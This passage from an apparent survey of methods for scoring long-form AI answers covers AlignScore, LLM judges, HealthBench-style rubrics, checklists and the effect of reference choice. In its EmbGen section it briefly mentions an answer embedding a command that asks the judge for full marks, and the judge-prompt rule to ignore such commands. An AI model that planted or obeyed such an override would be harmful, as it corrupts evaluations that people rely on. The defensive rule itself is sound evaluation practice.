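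These were good results in 2023, but they are mostly about summaries, and long-form answers are different. A summary should contain only what its source contains, so any unsupported statement is an error, but a model that answers a question from memory can add true statements that the ground truth lacks. Answers also include advice, hedges and sentences like "It depends on several things". No passage will support these, but they still count in the average. The benchmark summaries were also usually one to three sentences long, so a single false sentence had a large effect on the score.

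*PeerQA* (2025), a dataset of questions that peer reviewers asked about scientific papers, uses AlignScore to compare generated answers with reference answers. People rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the reference, and AlignScore's Spearman correlation with these ratings was a moderate 0.45.

### Newer sentence-level checkers

*MiniCheck* also introduced a family of small checkers meant to fix AlignScore's trouble with statements that contain several facts or need evidence from several sentences. Their training data is synthetic and was made in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 split a statement into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, and other documents that each left one out and usually no longer supported the statement. The second method removed sentences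 from real documents.

Further training AlignScore's model on about 14,000 such examples raised its average on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4% to 72.7%. The best version, built on a larger model and also trained on some existing inference data, reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Running it on the whole test set cost 24 cents, compared with 20 cents for AlignScore and $107 for GPT-4. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that cost matters because one answer can contain many sentences, each of which needs its own check.

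The best checkers are now much larger. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes "decision models" released in 2026, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. In mid-November, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard. The paper's own system, also called GauntletScore, puts questions to two decision models and, in about four cases out of five, a general-purpose model. It counts a contradiction only when two of them agree.

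The leaderboard has added an eleventh dataset since 2024, so the averages below use only the original ten. Its most relevant datasets here are LFQA and ExpertQA, which contain sentences from long-form answers.

| Checker | Parameters | Average of ten datasets | LFQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (2023) | 355 million | 70.4 | 84.5 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | 770 million | 74.7 | 85.2 | 59.0 |
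| GPT-4, as tested in 2024 | undisclosed | 75.3 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 27 billion | 78.4 | 89.0 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | several models | 78.7 | 89.3 | 60.0 |

AlignScore is clearly behind on average, but it matched GPT-4 on LFQA, and the 2026 systems are less than five points ahead of it there. On ExpertQA, where the questions come from experts in many fields, scores have risen about two points in three years, and every checker is still much closer to chance than to perfect. The gap between the last two rows means little, because Hobbs and Hinson report a 95% interval of about two points around their own average on all eleven datasets.

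AlignScore's worst result on this benchmark was 52.4%, barely above chance, on summaries of CNN news articles. Yet Zhong and Litman measured an AUROC of 0.70 for it on essentially the same data. The benchmark used a threshold of 0.5, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The results probably differ because AlignScore averages across sentences, so a three-sentence summary with one false sentence scores around 0.67 and passes. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is therefore safer to choose the threshold using labelled examples of the same kind, or to check each sentence separately.

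### Long texts

The leaderboard mostly tests single statements. On long texts, how AlignScore compares with newer checkers depends on the material. Zhong and Litman tested several checkers on summaries of long documents, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to the original MiniCheck models. Across the five kinds of documents above, average AUROC was 0.66 for AlignScore, 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Bespoke-MiniCheck. AlignScore was best on legal opinions, with 0.74 against 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Bespoke-MiniCheck, though that set is small.

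Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote texts in ways meant to preserve the meaning and measured how much six scores changed. AlignScore was among the least stable, especially on legal texts, while Bespoke-MiniCheck changed very little.

Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much source text they used to score each sentence. They retrieved the most similar source sentences, either alone or with one or two neighbours on each side. On legal texts, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no neighbours to 0.52 with one and 0.64 with two. On ScholarQABench, a set of long answers to experts' questions about computer science papers, it rose from 0.15 to 0.27. The texts being scored stayed the same, so with a threshold of 0.5, the average legal text would go from failing to passing only because the retrieval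 setting changed. They had no human ratings of these texts, so their results show that the score is unstable but not which setting is most accurate.

More capable writers make the task harder for every checker. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared checkers on one collection of long-document summaries with 5,299 labelled sentences, 392 of which contained errors. AlignScore flagged 904 sentences but found only about 39% of the errors. FineSurE, which prompts a large language model to reason about each sentence, flagged 1,129 and found about 73%.

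AlignScore's Pearson correlation with human labels was 0.40 for summaries written by older summarizers, 0.30 for those by open language models and −0.04 for those by proprietary models such as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's correlation also fell, from 0.54 to 0.02, and the highest correlation on the proprietary models' summaries was Gemini's, at 0.14. Part of the drop may come from those summaries having fewer errors, which leaves less variation for any score to track. But some of the remaining errors were also subtler. One summary called a character a space pirate when the story was about a hunter of space pirates, and AlignScore was among the checkers that missed the error.

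## How an LLM judge scores an answer with a reference or a rubric

Unlike ROUGE-L and AlignScore, an LLM judge normally receives the question too, so it can accept "Yes, it does" as a correct reply and mark down a true paragraph that answers a different question. What its score measures depends on the prompt and on how a program turns the judge's replies into a number, because the judge has no built-in formula.

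### What goes in and what comes out

*EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete prompt for judging an answer against a reference. The judge, GPT-5, receives the question, the reference answer, the generated answer and detailed instructions. It must use only those three texts and no outside knowledge, though the instruction doesn't guarantee that it will. It must also ignore any commands inside the texts, since an answer could include a line asking for full marks.

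The judge grades four things as "Strong", "Adequate" or "Weak":

- Factual accuracy: whether the reference backs the claims in the answer. Missing information doesn't lower this grade.
- Completeness: whether the answer contains everything the question requires, going by the reference.
- Relevance: whether the answer stays on the question.
- Clarity: whether the answer is easy to follow, right or wrong.

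The judge returns each grade with one to three sentences of reasoning, in a fixed format that a program can read. The program counts the answer as correct if factual accuracy is "Strong" and completeness is at least "Adequate".

Despite its name, the factual accuracy grade measures whether the reference supports what the answer says, while completeness measures how much of the reference the answer covers. For example, suppose the four facts are the reference for the earlier answer about who ruled France in 1830. Everything in that answer is true, but the reference doesn't support the sentence about Versailles, so factual accuracy should be "Adequate" at best. Completeness should be "Weak" because the answer omits one of the two kings, so it fails on both grades.

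The grades for factual accuracy and completeness can also rank systems differently. On their most varied test set, Lenin and colleagues compared models trained on data from their own method, EmbGen, and from a rival, EntiGraph. With the larger training budget, EntiGraph scored higher on factual accuracy (1.46 against 1.25, where 3 is "Strong") but lower on completeness (1.08 against 1.40). Under the combined rule, 2.0% of EntiGraph's answers and 6.8% of EmbGen's were correct. A rule based on factual accuracy alone might well have reversed the order.

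### Grading one answer or comparing two

A judge can also compare two answers. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical language models, the judge receives a medical question and two answers, with no reference, and returns "Model 1", "Model 2" or "Equal". A model's win rate is its share of wins plus half its share of ties. This score is purely relative. A poor answer can beat a worse one, so a win rate of 80% doesn't show how many of the model's answers were good.

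In either setup, the judge can give one overall verdict or a separate verdict on each criterion, and the two don't have to match. *MeditronFO* used the same judge both ways to compare one of its models with the model it started from. The new model's win rate was 89.1% overall, higher than on any of the five separate criteria, where it ranged from 74.7% (safety) to 87.9% (clarity). One possible reason is that the judge finds more ties on a single criterion, and ties pull a win rate towards 50%.

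### Scoring with a rubric

The best-known rubric benchmark for long answers is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by models. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, and the median conversation has 11. (In some other benchmarks, models write the criteria.)

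Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and −8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. For each criterion, GPT-4.1 gets a separate request with the conversation and the answer, and decides only whether the answer meets that criterion. A program then computes

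score = points for all the criteria met / sum of the positive points

Suppose someone asks whether aspirin makes people bleed more, and the answer is "Yes, aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, and alcohol adds to it. Low doses carry no risk." An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding | +5 | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor before stopping prescribed aspirin | +3 | No |
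| Names something that adds to the risk | +2 | Yes |
| Says that low doses carry no risk | −4 | Yes |

An answer meets the last criterion by making the error, so the score is (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.30. The positive criteria alone give 0.70, which is coverage weighted by importance, and the false sentence subtracts 0.40.

An answer that only advised asking a doctor before stopping would also get 0.30, although it doesn't answer the question. An error lowers the score only if a criterion covers it. If the answer added that aspirin cures colds, it would still get 0.30 under this rubric. HealthBench partly addresses this problem with general criteria about incorrect information.

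An overall grade for the same answer could be quite different. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge might give it a 4 because most of it is right, or a 2 because the last sentence could hurt someone. Converted to a scale of 0 to 1, that 2 can become 0.40 (divided by 5) or 0.25 (if 1 counts as zero). Under the rule in *EmbGen*, a false claim this important makes factual accuracy "Weak", so the answer counts as incorrect. In *ClinConsensus*, each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit.

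A HealthBench score can also be negative. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which tests a medical assistant made by its authors' company, describes a question about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user early on to call for help, −10 for not doing so, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant mentioned fluids but not calling for help or the dose, so it scored −3 out of 25, or −0.12. One early sentence about calling for help would have raised that to 17/25, or 0.68, because leaving it out both missed 10 points and lost another 10.

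Because an answer's score can be negative, the final result depends on whether negative scores are replaced with zero before or after averaging. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure averages the scores of all the conversations, then replaces a negative average with zero. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode replaces each negative answer score with zero before averaging. If half of a model's answers scored −0.12 and the other half scored 0.68, the official procedure would give 0.28 and the pseudocode would give 0.34.

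An average rubric score can hide uneven performance and specific errors. Agnoli and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 HealthBench questions and graded the AI Overviews that appeared above the results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% on accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness criteria. Where a rubric included a criterion for a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews made that claim.

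Longer answers also have an advantage, because about 70% of the criteria in that study describe content to include. One model in *MeditronFO* wrote answers three times as long as those of the model it started from (5,023 characters against 1,644) and scored 16 points higher on HealthBench's 100-point scale. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 6 points.

### How well the grader matches physicians

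OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as a grader by having physicians make the same yes-or-no decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, each a response paired with one criterion. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader can't do well on this measure by always choosing "met", even though physicians chose it 77% of the time.

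GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians slightly better than they agree among themselves, but that is a fairly low standard, since the physicians, usually two per case, were split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-specified questions might therefore reduce some disagreement.

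The test covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. The agreement figures don't measure how well GPT-4.1 judges these single-conversation criteria, which make up most of the criteria behind a typical score.

### Checklists and key facts

HealthBench combines coverage, errors and style into one score. Other methods measure coverage separately by having the judge check one piece of required content at a time.

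Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, start from texts that experts wrote, such as summaries of legal cases and clinical notes. Each of their 11 tasks has a checklist that experts designed or approved. For a legal summary it has 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy sought. The scoring has three steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts what the expert's text contains on each item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing.
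2. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same for the generated text.
3. GPT-4o compares the two entries for each item in both directions.

Recall is the share of items for which the generated entry contains everything in the expert's entry, and precision is the share for which the expert's entry contains everything in the generated one. Suppose the expert's entry for the remedy is "damages and an injunction". If a summary mentions only damages, the item counts toward precision but not recall. If it mentions both remedies and adds a public apology, the item counts toward recall but not precision.

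The best of 11 models had an average F1 of 26.8%. Models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the items, so a judge that checked only whether each topic came up would have given much higher scores. Ruan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the comparisons for four tasks, and its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that the two models apply the procedure in much the same way, but not that experts would agree with them.

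Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) point out in *LongRecall* that a judge given two long texts in one prompt tends to lose track of details, and sometimes matches a statement in the reference with itself instead of with the answer. Instead of using a fixed checklist, their method splits the reference and the answer into facts that make sense on their own. For each reference fact, it first finds facts in the answer with similar wording and asks a language model whether they imply the reference fact, alone or together. If they don't, it searches the answer again for facts with similar meaning and repeats the check. A reference fact that fails both rounds counts as uncovered. For the answer about France, the method should give the same coverage as counting by hand, 0.50, and also list the two missing facts.

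The check matters because matching names alone can give the wrong result. In one of Ardestani and colleagues' examples, the question asks for influential European film directors, and the answer mentions Jean-Luc Godard only as an inspiration for someone else. Matching names would count Godard as covered. The same answer calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", which a search for his name would miss. The search steps can still cause errors, because the language model never receives the right fact if neither step finds it.

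The Retrieval Augmented Generation track at TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, calls such facts "nuggets" and labels each one "vital" or "okay". Its strict vital score counts only the vital ones. If the vital nuggets for the France question were the two kings, an answer that named only those kings would cover every vital nugget but only two of the four facts.

Either people or a language model can write the nuggets and decide which ones an answer contains. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compares fully automatic scoring with manual scoring. The two correlated strongly on systems' average scores, but Kendall's correlation was only 0.30 to 0.44 on the scores of individual answers. The strict vital score seems especially sensitive to who does the scoring, since it had the weakest agreement between manual and automatic scoring in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval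 Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

Like recall in ROUGE-L, coverage can't fall when an answer gets longer. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) found that strict vital scores tended to rise with answer length and recommended weighing score against length.

### What else changes the number

The judge model can change a score a lot even when the answers and criteria stay the same. *MeditronFO* had two judges grade one model's HealthBench answers:

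| Judge | All conversations | 1,000 hardest | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The gap ranges from 6 to 16 points, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the two judges' scores comparable. OpenAI had reported 53.0 for the same model on all conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That score was for a separate set of answers, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, Gemma-4-31B had a macro-F1 of 0.698 with the physicians, close to GPT-4.1's, so similar agreement with physicians on the general criteria doesn't guarantee similar scores.

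When LLM judges compare two models' answers, the choice of judge can change which model wins. One *MeditronFO* model's win rate against Google's MedGemma-27B was 28.9% with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, 41.4% with Gemma-4-31B and 71.7% with Nemotron-3.5.

A judge may also favour whichever of the two answers comes first, so *MeditronFO* ran every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. The verdict of one judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, changed on 11% to 65% of questions, depending on the models being compared.

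The rule for ties also affects how often a judge agrees with clinicians. *MeditronFO* tested judges on 576 pairs of answers on which all the clinicians had given the same verdict. Nemotron-3.5 agreed with the clinicians on 75.9% of pairs when the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders, and on 66.1% when a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Agreement fell to 21.0% under a third rule, which counted a tie whenever the probability of "Equal" was within 0.3 of the more likely answer's probability.

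A judge may also score the same answer differently from run to run. Lenin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, but still ran their judge ten times per answer and averaged the results. Averaging reduces this random variation, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

### RULERS

RULERS, a procedure from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combines three remedies:

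- A fixed checklist. A language model turns the rubric into 20 items once, and the judge uses the same list for every text, marking each item absent, partly present or clearly present.
- Quoted evidence. The judge has to quote the text in support of its decisions, and where possible a program checks that the quotes are really there.
- Calibration. Using 200 texts that people have scored, a statistical model learns to turn the judge's decisions into a score. A second step adjusts the spread of the scores to match the human ones.

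Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on two sets of essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from structured data. None of them is question answering, so the results may not carry over fully. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the values were:

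| Method | Essays (ASAP 2.0) | Essays by English learners (DREsS) | Summaries (SummHF) | Texts from data (WebNLG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
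| RULERS without matching the spread | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement over one overall score, so it is an easy first step for anyone who has some human scores. Removing the step that matches the spread also hurt results the most on every dataset, although on the summaries removing the fixed checklist hurt them just as much. The evidence for the quotes is weaker, because removing them lowered agreement by only 0.02 on three of the four datasets, which is within the margin of error. However, the quotes do let a person check the basis for a decision.

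Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it. RULERS stayed fairly stable, while methods that work directly from the rubric's text tended to shift more.

RULERS wasn't the best method with every judge model. With two Llama models, a simpler checklist method called CheckEval agreed better with people on the summaries (0.26 against 0.21 with the smaller model, and 0.46 against 0.45 with the larger). RULERS also used more tokens, about 4,800 per essay on ASAP 2.0 compared with 1,400 for one overall score.

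## Why one answer gets different scores against different ground truths

Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" and two generated answers:

- Answer A: "Air scatters blue light more than red light. At sunset the light crosses more air." (15 words)
- Answer B: "Air scatters blue light more than red light." (8 words)

Everything in both answers is true. Suppose three texts are available to score them against:

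- Ground truth 1 is a short reference answer, identical to answer B.
- Ground truth 2 is another reference answer: "Short wavelengths bounce off gas molecules so blue reaches your eyes from every direction." (14 words)
- Ground truth 3 is a source passage: "Air scatters blue light more than red light. At sunset the light crosses more air, so most of the blue is gone and red remains. Violet is scattered even more, but the eye is less sensitive to it." (38 words)

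The ROUGE-L scores below are exact F1 values. The AlignScore entries are estimates of what a good model should give, based on reasoning without running the model.

| Ground truth | ROUGE-L, A | ROUGE-L, B | AlignScore, A | AlignScore, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/23 = 0.70 | 1.00 | about half | near 1 |
| 2 | 2/29 = 0.07 | 2/22 = 0.09 | half at most | hard to predict |
| 3 | 30/53 = 0.57 | 16/46 = 0.35 | near 1 | near 1 |

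With ROUGE-L, B scores clearly higher than A against ground truth 1, and clearly lower against ground truth 3. With AlignScore, B scores higher against ground truth 1, and the two answers tie against ground truth 3. B's AlignScore against ground truth 2 is hard to predict because that ground truth implies that air scatters blue light but doesn't mention red.

The ground truth could also be a rubric with three equally weighted criteria: the answer states that air scatters light, states that it scatters blue more than red, and explains why the sky isn't violet. Both answers meet only the first two, so both score 2/3.

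### Length and wording

Against ground truth 3, both answers get the highest ROUGE-L F1 possible for their lengths, because all their words appear in it in the same order. A also gets the highest score possible for its length against ground truth 1. Those three scores are below 1 only because the answers and ground truths differ in length, which also explains why the answer that scores higher changes with the ground truth.

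Ground truth 2 is almost the same length as A, so A could score at most 28/29, or 0.97. It scores 0.07 because the only word the two texts share is "blue". Most of the gap comes from different wording, since ground truth 2 gives much the same explanation as A's first sentence.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) shows how much length can matter with real answers. Blind and low-vision people asked questions about photos they had taken. Experts, GPT-4V and Gemini wrote 360 long answers, which the study scored once against short answers from crowdworkers and once against the experts' long answers. METEOR in the table is a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms.

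| Score | GPT-4V, short references | Gemini, short references | GPT-4V, long references | Gemini, long references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

With the long references, Gemini no longer leads on ROUGE, and GPT-4V goes from trailing Gemini on METEOR to clearly leading it. The LLM judge rates GPT-4V higher with either set of references, but the margin more than doubles with the long ones. The people who ranked the answers also preferred GPT-4V.

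The study also kept only the sentences that directly answered the question and scored those against the short references. GPT-4V's ROUGE score rose from 0.04 to 0.19 and Gemini's from 0.19 to 0.22. Most of Gemini's original lead therefore came from including less text beyond the direct answer.

### What the ground truth leaves out

A's AlignScore drops to about half against ground truth 1 because that reference doesn't mention sunset. Unlike differences in length and wording, differences in what the references include affect the score even if the metric matches every paraphrase correctly.

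The choice of ground truth also affects coverage, which AlignScore measures when the two texts are swapped. Ground truth 1 has a single sentence, and both answers support it, so both should score near 1. Ground truth 3 has three sentences, and each answer fully supports only the first, so both should score about a third. Answer A gets little or no credit for containing half of the second sentence.

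How an LLM judge treats the sunset sentence depends partly on its prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) uses a prompt that gives the judge a reference and tells it to discourage content beyond that reference. Under that instruction, the sunset sentence should count against A with ground truth 1 but not with ground truth 3.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how often a judge objects to true content that a reference omits. They used 310 news summaries in which human annotators had already marked the errors, with 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones. The same judge looked for errors with four different sets of material:

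| What the judge saw | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 80% | 0.565 |
| The summary and a human-written reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The summary and the article | 31% | 0.769 |
| The summary, the reference and the article | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with only a reference than with nothing to check the summary against. Kumar and colleagues think this is because good summaries of the same article include different facts, so a correct sentence with no counterpart in the reference looks unsupported.

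More surprisingly, adding the reference to the article undid most of the improvement from using the article. The judge could have found support for the correct sentences in the article, but it behaved more as if it had only the reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they didn't test this. The experiment used one judge and one dataset, and a language model checked whether the errors the judge reported matched the marked ones.

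The result reversed on questions with a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 when given the reference answer and 0.852 when given the source material. A correct answer to such a question repeats the reference, so it adds little that the judge could penalize. Open questions like the one about the sky are more like the summaries, because they have many acceptable answers.

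### Who writes the rubric

In the sky example, a rubric removes the effects of length and wording, but someone still has to choose which content to score. No criterion covers sunset, so A's second sentence doesn't affect its score. Both answers lose a third of the points for omitting violet, which ground truths 1 and 2 also omit. If a sunset criterion replaced the violet one, A would get 3/3 and B would still get 2/3. A researcher using ASQA has a similar choice between checking a paragraph for the listed short answers and comparing it with a long reference using ROUGE-L.

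Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, measured how much a score depends on who writes the rubric. They used 300 HealthBench questions with answers written by physicians. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote a new rubric for each question, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, graded the answers against both the new rubric and the physicians' original one, using the same scoring formula.

The RubricRAG paper compares several ways of getting the model to write rubrics. In one, the model sees only the question and general instructions. In another, it also sees 20 random questions with their physician-written rubrics. The RubricRAG method instead looks up the 20 most similar questions and shows the model their rubrics.

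| Who wrote the rubric | Average score | Spearman correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.366 | 1.00 |
| Model, no examples | −0.035 | 0.43 |
| Model, random examples | 0.397 | 0.47 |
| Model, examples from similar questions | 0.408 | 0.55 |

The last row is for a version of the model that didn't reason before writing. With reasoning, the average was 0.374 and the correlation 0.50. Dhole and Agichtein also trained the model on the physicians' rubrics in two ways, which gave averages of 0.287 and 0.134.

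The same answers therefore scored anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.41. The rubrics written with random examples gave an average within 0.031 of the physicians' average, but the correlation between scores for individual answers was only 0.47, so the answers ranked quite differently under the two.

The negative average probably comes partly from a mistake in how the model assigned points. HealthBench reserves negative points for errors. Dhole and Agichtein print one rubric that the model wrote without examples, for a question about a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Five of its ten criteria subtract points for good behaviour. One, worth −4 points, reads "Does not downplay the urgency of complications in a resource-limited setting". An answer that did everything right would earn 17 points, lose 17 and score 0. The RubricRAG rubric for the same question has only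 one such criterion.

The rubrics also differed in content. Dhole and Agichtein compared individual criteria on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 and counted anything below 0.2 as unmatched. Without examples, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched nothing the physicians had written. With examples from similar questions, the two figures fell to 41% and 42%, but the model repeated itself more. For the woman in labour, the rubric written without examples was vaguer than the physicians' rubric, which listed specific complications and explained how to work with the health post's staff while waiting for transport.

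*RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that giving the models more computing time did not close the gap.

The physicians' answers averaged only 0.366 even when scored against the physicians' own rubrics. HealthBench acknowledges that those answers aren't perfect, and Qwen3-4B is a small judge. But we would also expect a low score if two experts chose to include different things.

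### References that resemble one of the answers

Answer B gets a perfect score against ground truth 1 because the two are the same text. Outside this example, an answer can nearly match a ground truth by accident.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, found a case in a benchmark for labelling personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in six languages. Two annotators had labelled almost every text independently, and the benchmark's official labels were supposed to settle their disagreements. Experts had also labelled a sample of 2,628 texts again from scratch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated each annotator's labels as if they were a system's output and scored them against both sets of labels:

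| Scored output | F1 against the official labels | F1 against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.62 | 86.67 |
| Second annotator | 88.79 | 86.79 |

The first annotator led by almost three points on the official labels but was practically level on the experts' labels. This happened because the benchmark had an undocumented default of keeping the first annotator's labels, which it did in 98.7% of cases where the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed the text again. In Hindi, the first annotator led by 3.97 points on the official labels and trailed by 1.30 on the experts' labels, though the second difference was too small to rule out chance.

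This study scored labels rather than long answers, so the size of the effect may be different for long answers, but the same mechanism could apply. If one of the models being compared wrote the reference answers, or drafted them for a person to edit, its own answers would probably share more of the references' wording and choice of content than the other models' answers would.

### Wrong and outdated references

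If ground truth 1 mistakenly read "Air scatters red light more than blue light," answer B would still be correct, but its ROUGE-L score would drop from 1.00 to 0.75 because six of its eight words would still match in order. Its AlignScore should drop from near 1 to near 0, because the reference would contradict it. An LLM judge that follows its instructions should also mark B wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that relies on the reference it receives. So when the reference is wrong, a score that captures meaning well can penalise a correct answer more than word matching does.

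The best recent evidence on how common such mistakes are comes from physics questions with short final answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists checked the questions and reference solutions in six benchmarks. In CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions about condensed matter, they repaired 29 questions or solutions and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Some of the repairs added missing assumptions to the questions, so wrong references explain only part of the gain.

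In UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, the physicists reviewed 22 cases in which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. They attributed 18 to a flawed question or reference answer and only one to the model. These were the cases most likely to involve a flaw, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole benchmark.

A reference can also be right when it is written and wrong later. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers change over time, such as which country has the most people. One dataset from 2023 still gives China as the answer, although India has since overtaken it. The study compared references in five datasets with current answers from the web. By July 2025, 24% of the references for time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, the original source of ASQA's questions, were out of date.

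The highest share of changed answers was 64%, for BoolQ. That seems high for yes-or-no questions, since it means most of the answers flipped. Annotators judged about one in ten of a sample of the search results to be wrong, so some of the apparent changes may be errors.

Outdated references lower the scores of models with up-to-date knowledge the most. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-14B gave a current answer that was marked wrong against the reference 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the older Llama-2-7B. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 24%, which would mean it knew the current answer to almost every question with an outdated reference. But Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract the current answers from the search results, so its own answers may have had an advantage.

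One outdated date in the reference has little effect on a long answer's ROUGE-L or AlignScore, but an LLM judge that gives one overall verdict could mark the whole answer wrong because of that date.

### Scoring with several references

If no single reference is right for every good answer, one remedy is to use several, but the result then depends on how the scores are combined. The next table shows ROUGE-L for the sky answers, treating ground truth 3 as a long reference answer.

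| References | Highest, A | Highest, B | Average, A | Average, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Adding ground truth 1 gives B the higher score by either method. B leads by 0.30 when we take the highest score, which depends only on the closest reference, but by only 0.04 when we average over all three references. A new reference can therefore change a ranking abruptly when we take the highest score, while averaging limits the influence of any one reference.

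*References Matter* tested this on summaries, first scoring each human-written summary against the other human summaries of the same document. Average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100 in the three datasets, so a low score doesn't show that a text is worse than a human-written one.

They then picked references at random, ranked the summarization systems, and repeated this 100 times to see how similar the rankings were. With one reference per document, ROUGE rankings often changed from one draw to the next. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, taking the highest ROUGE score across references required five to ten references to make the rankings as stable as BERTScore's were with one. (BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves.) Averaging the scores made the rankings more stable than taking the highest, and with more than three references, averaged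 ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, so it also matters whether extra references bring scores closer to people's judgments. On SummEval they did, at least for older systems. Kryściński and colleagues got a different result using the same extra references but different human ratings. On summaries by four newer language models, extra references made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation with people's judgments. All these correlations were weak.

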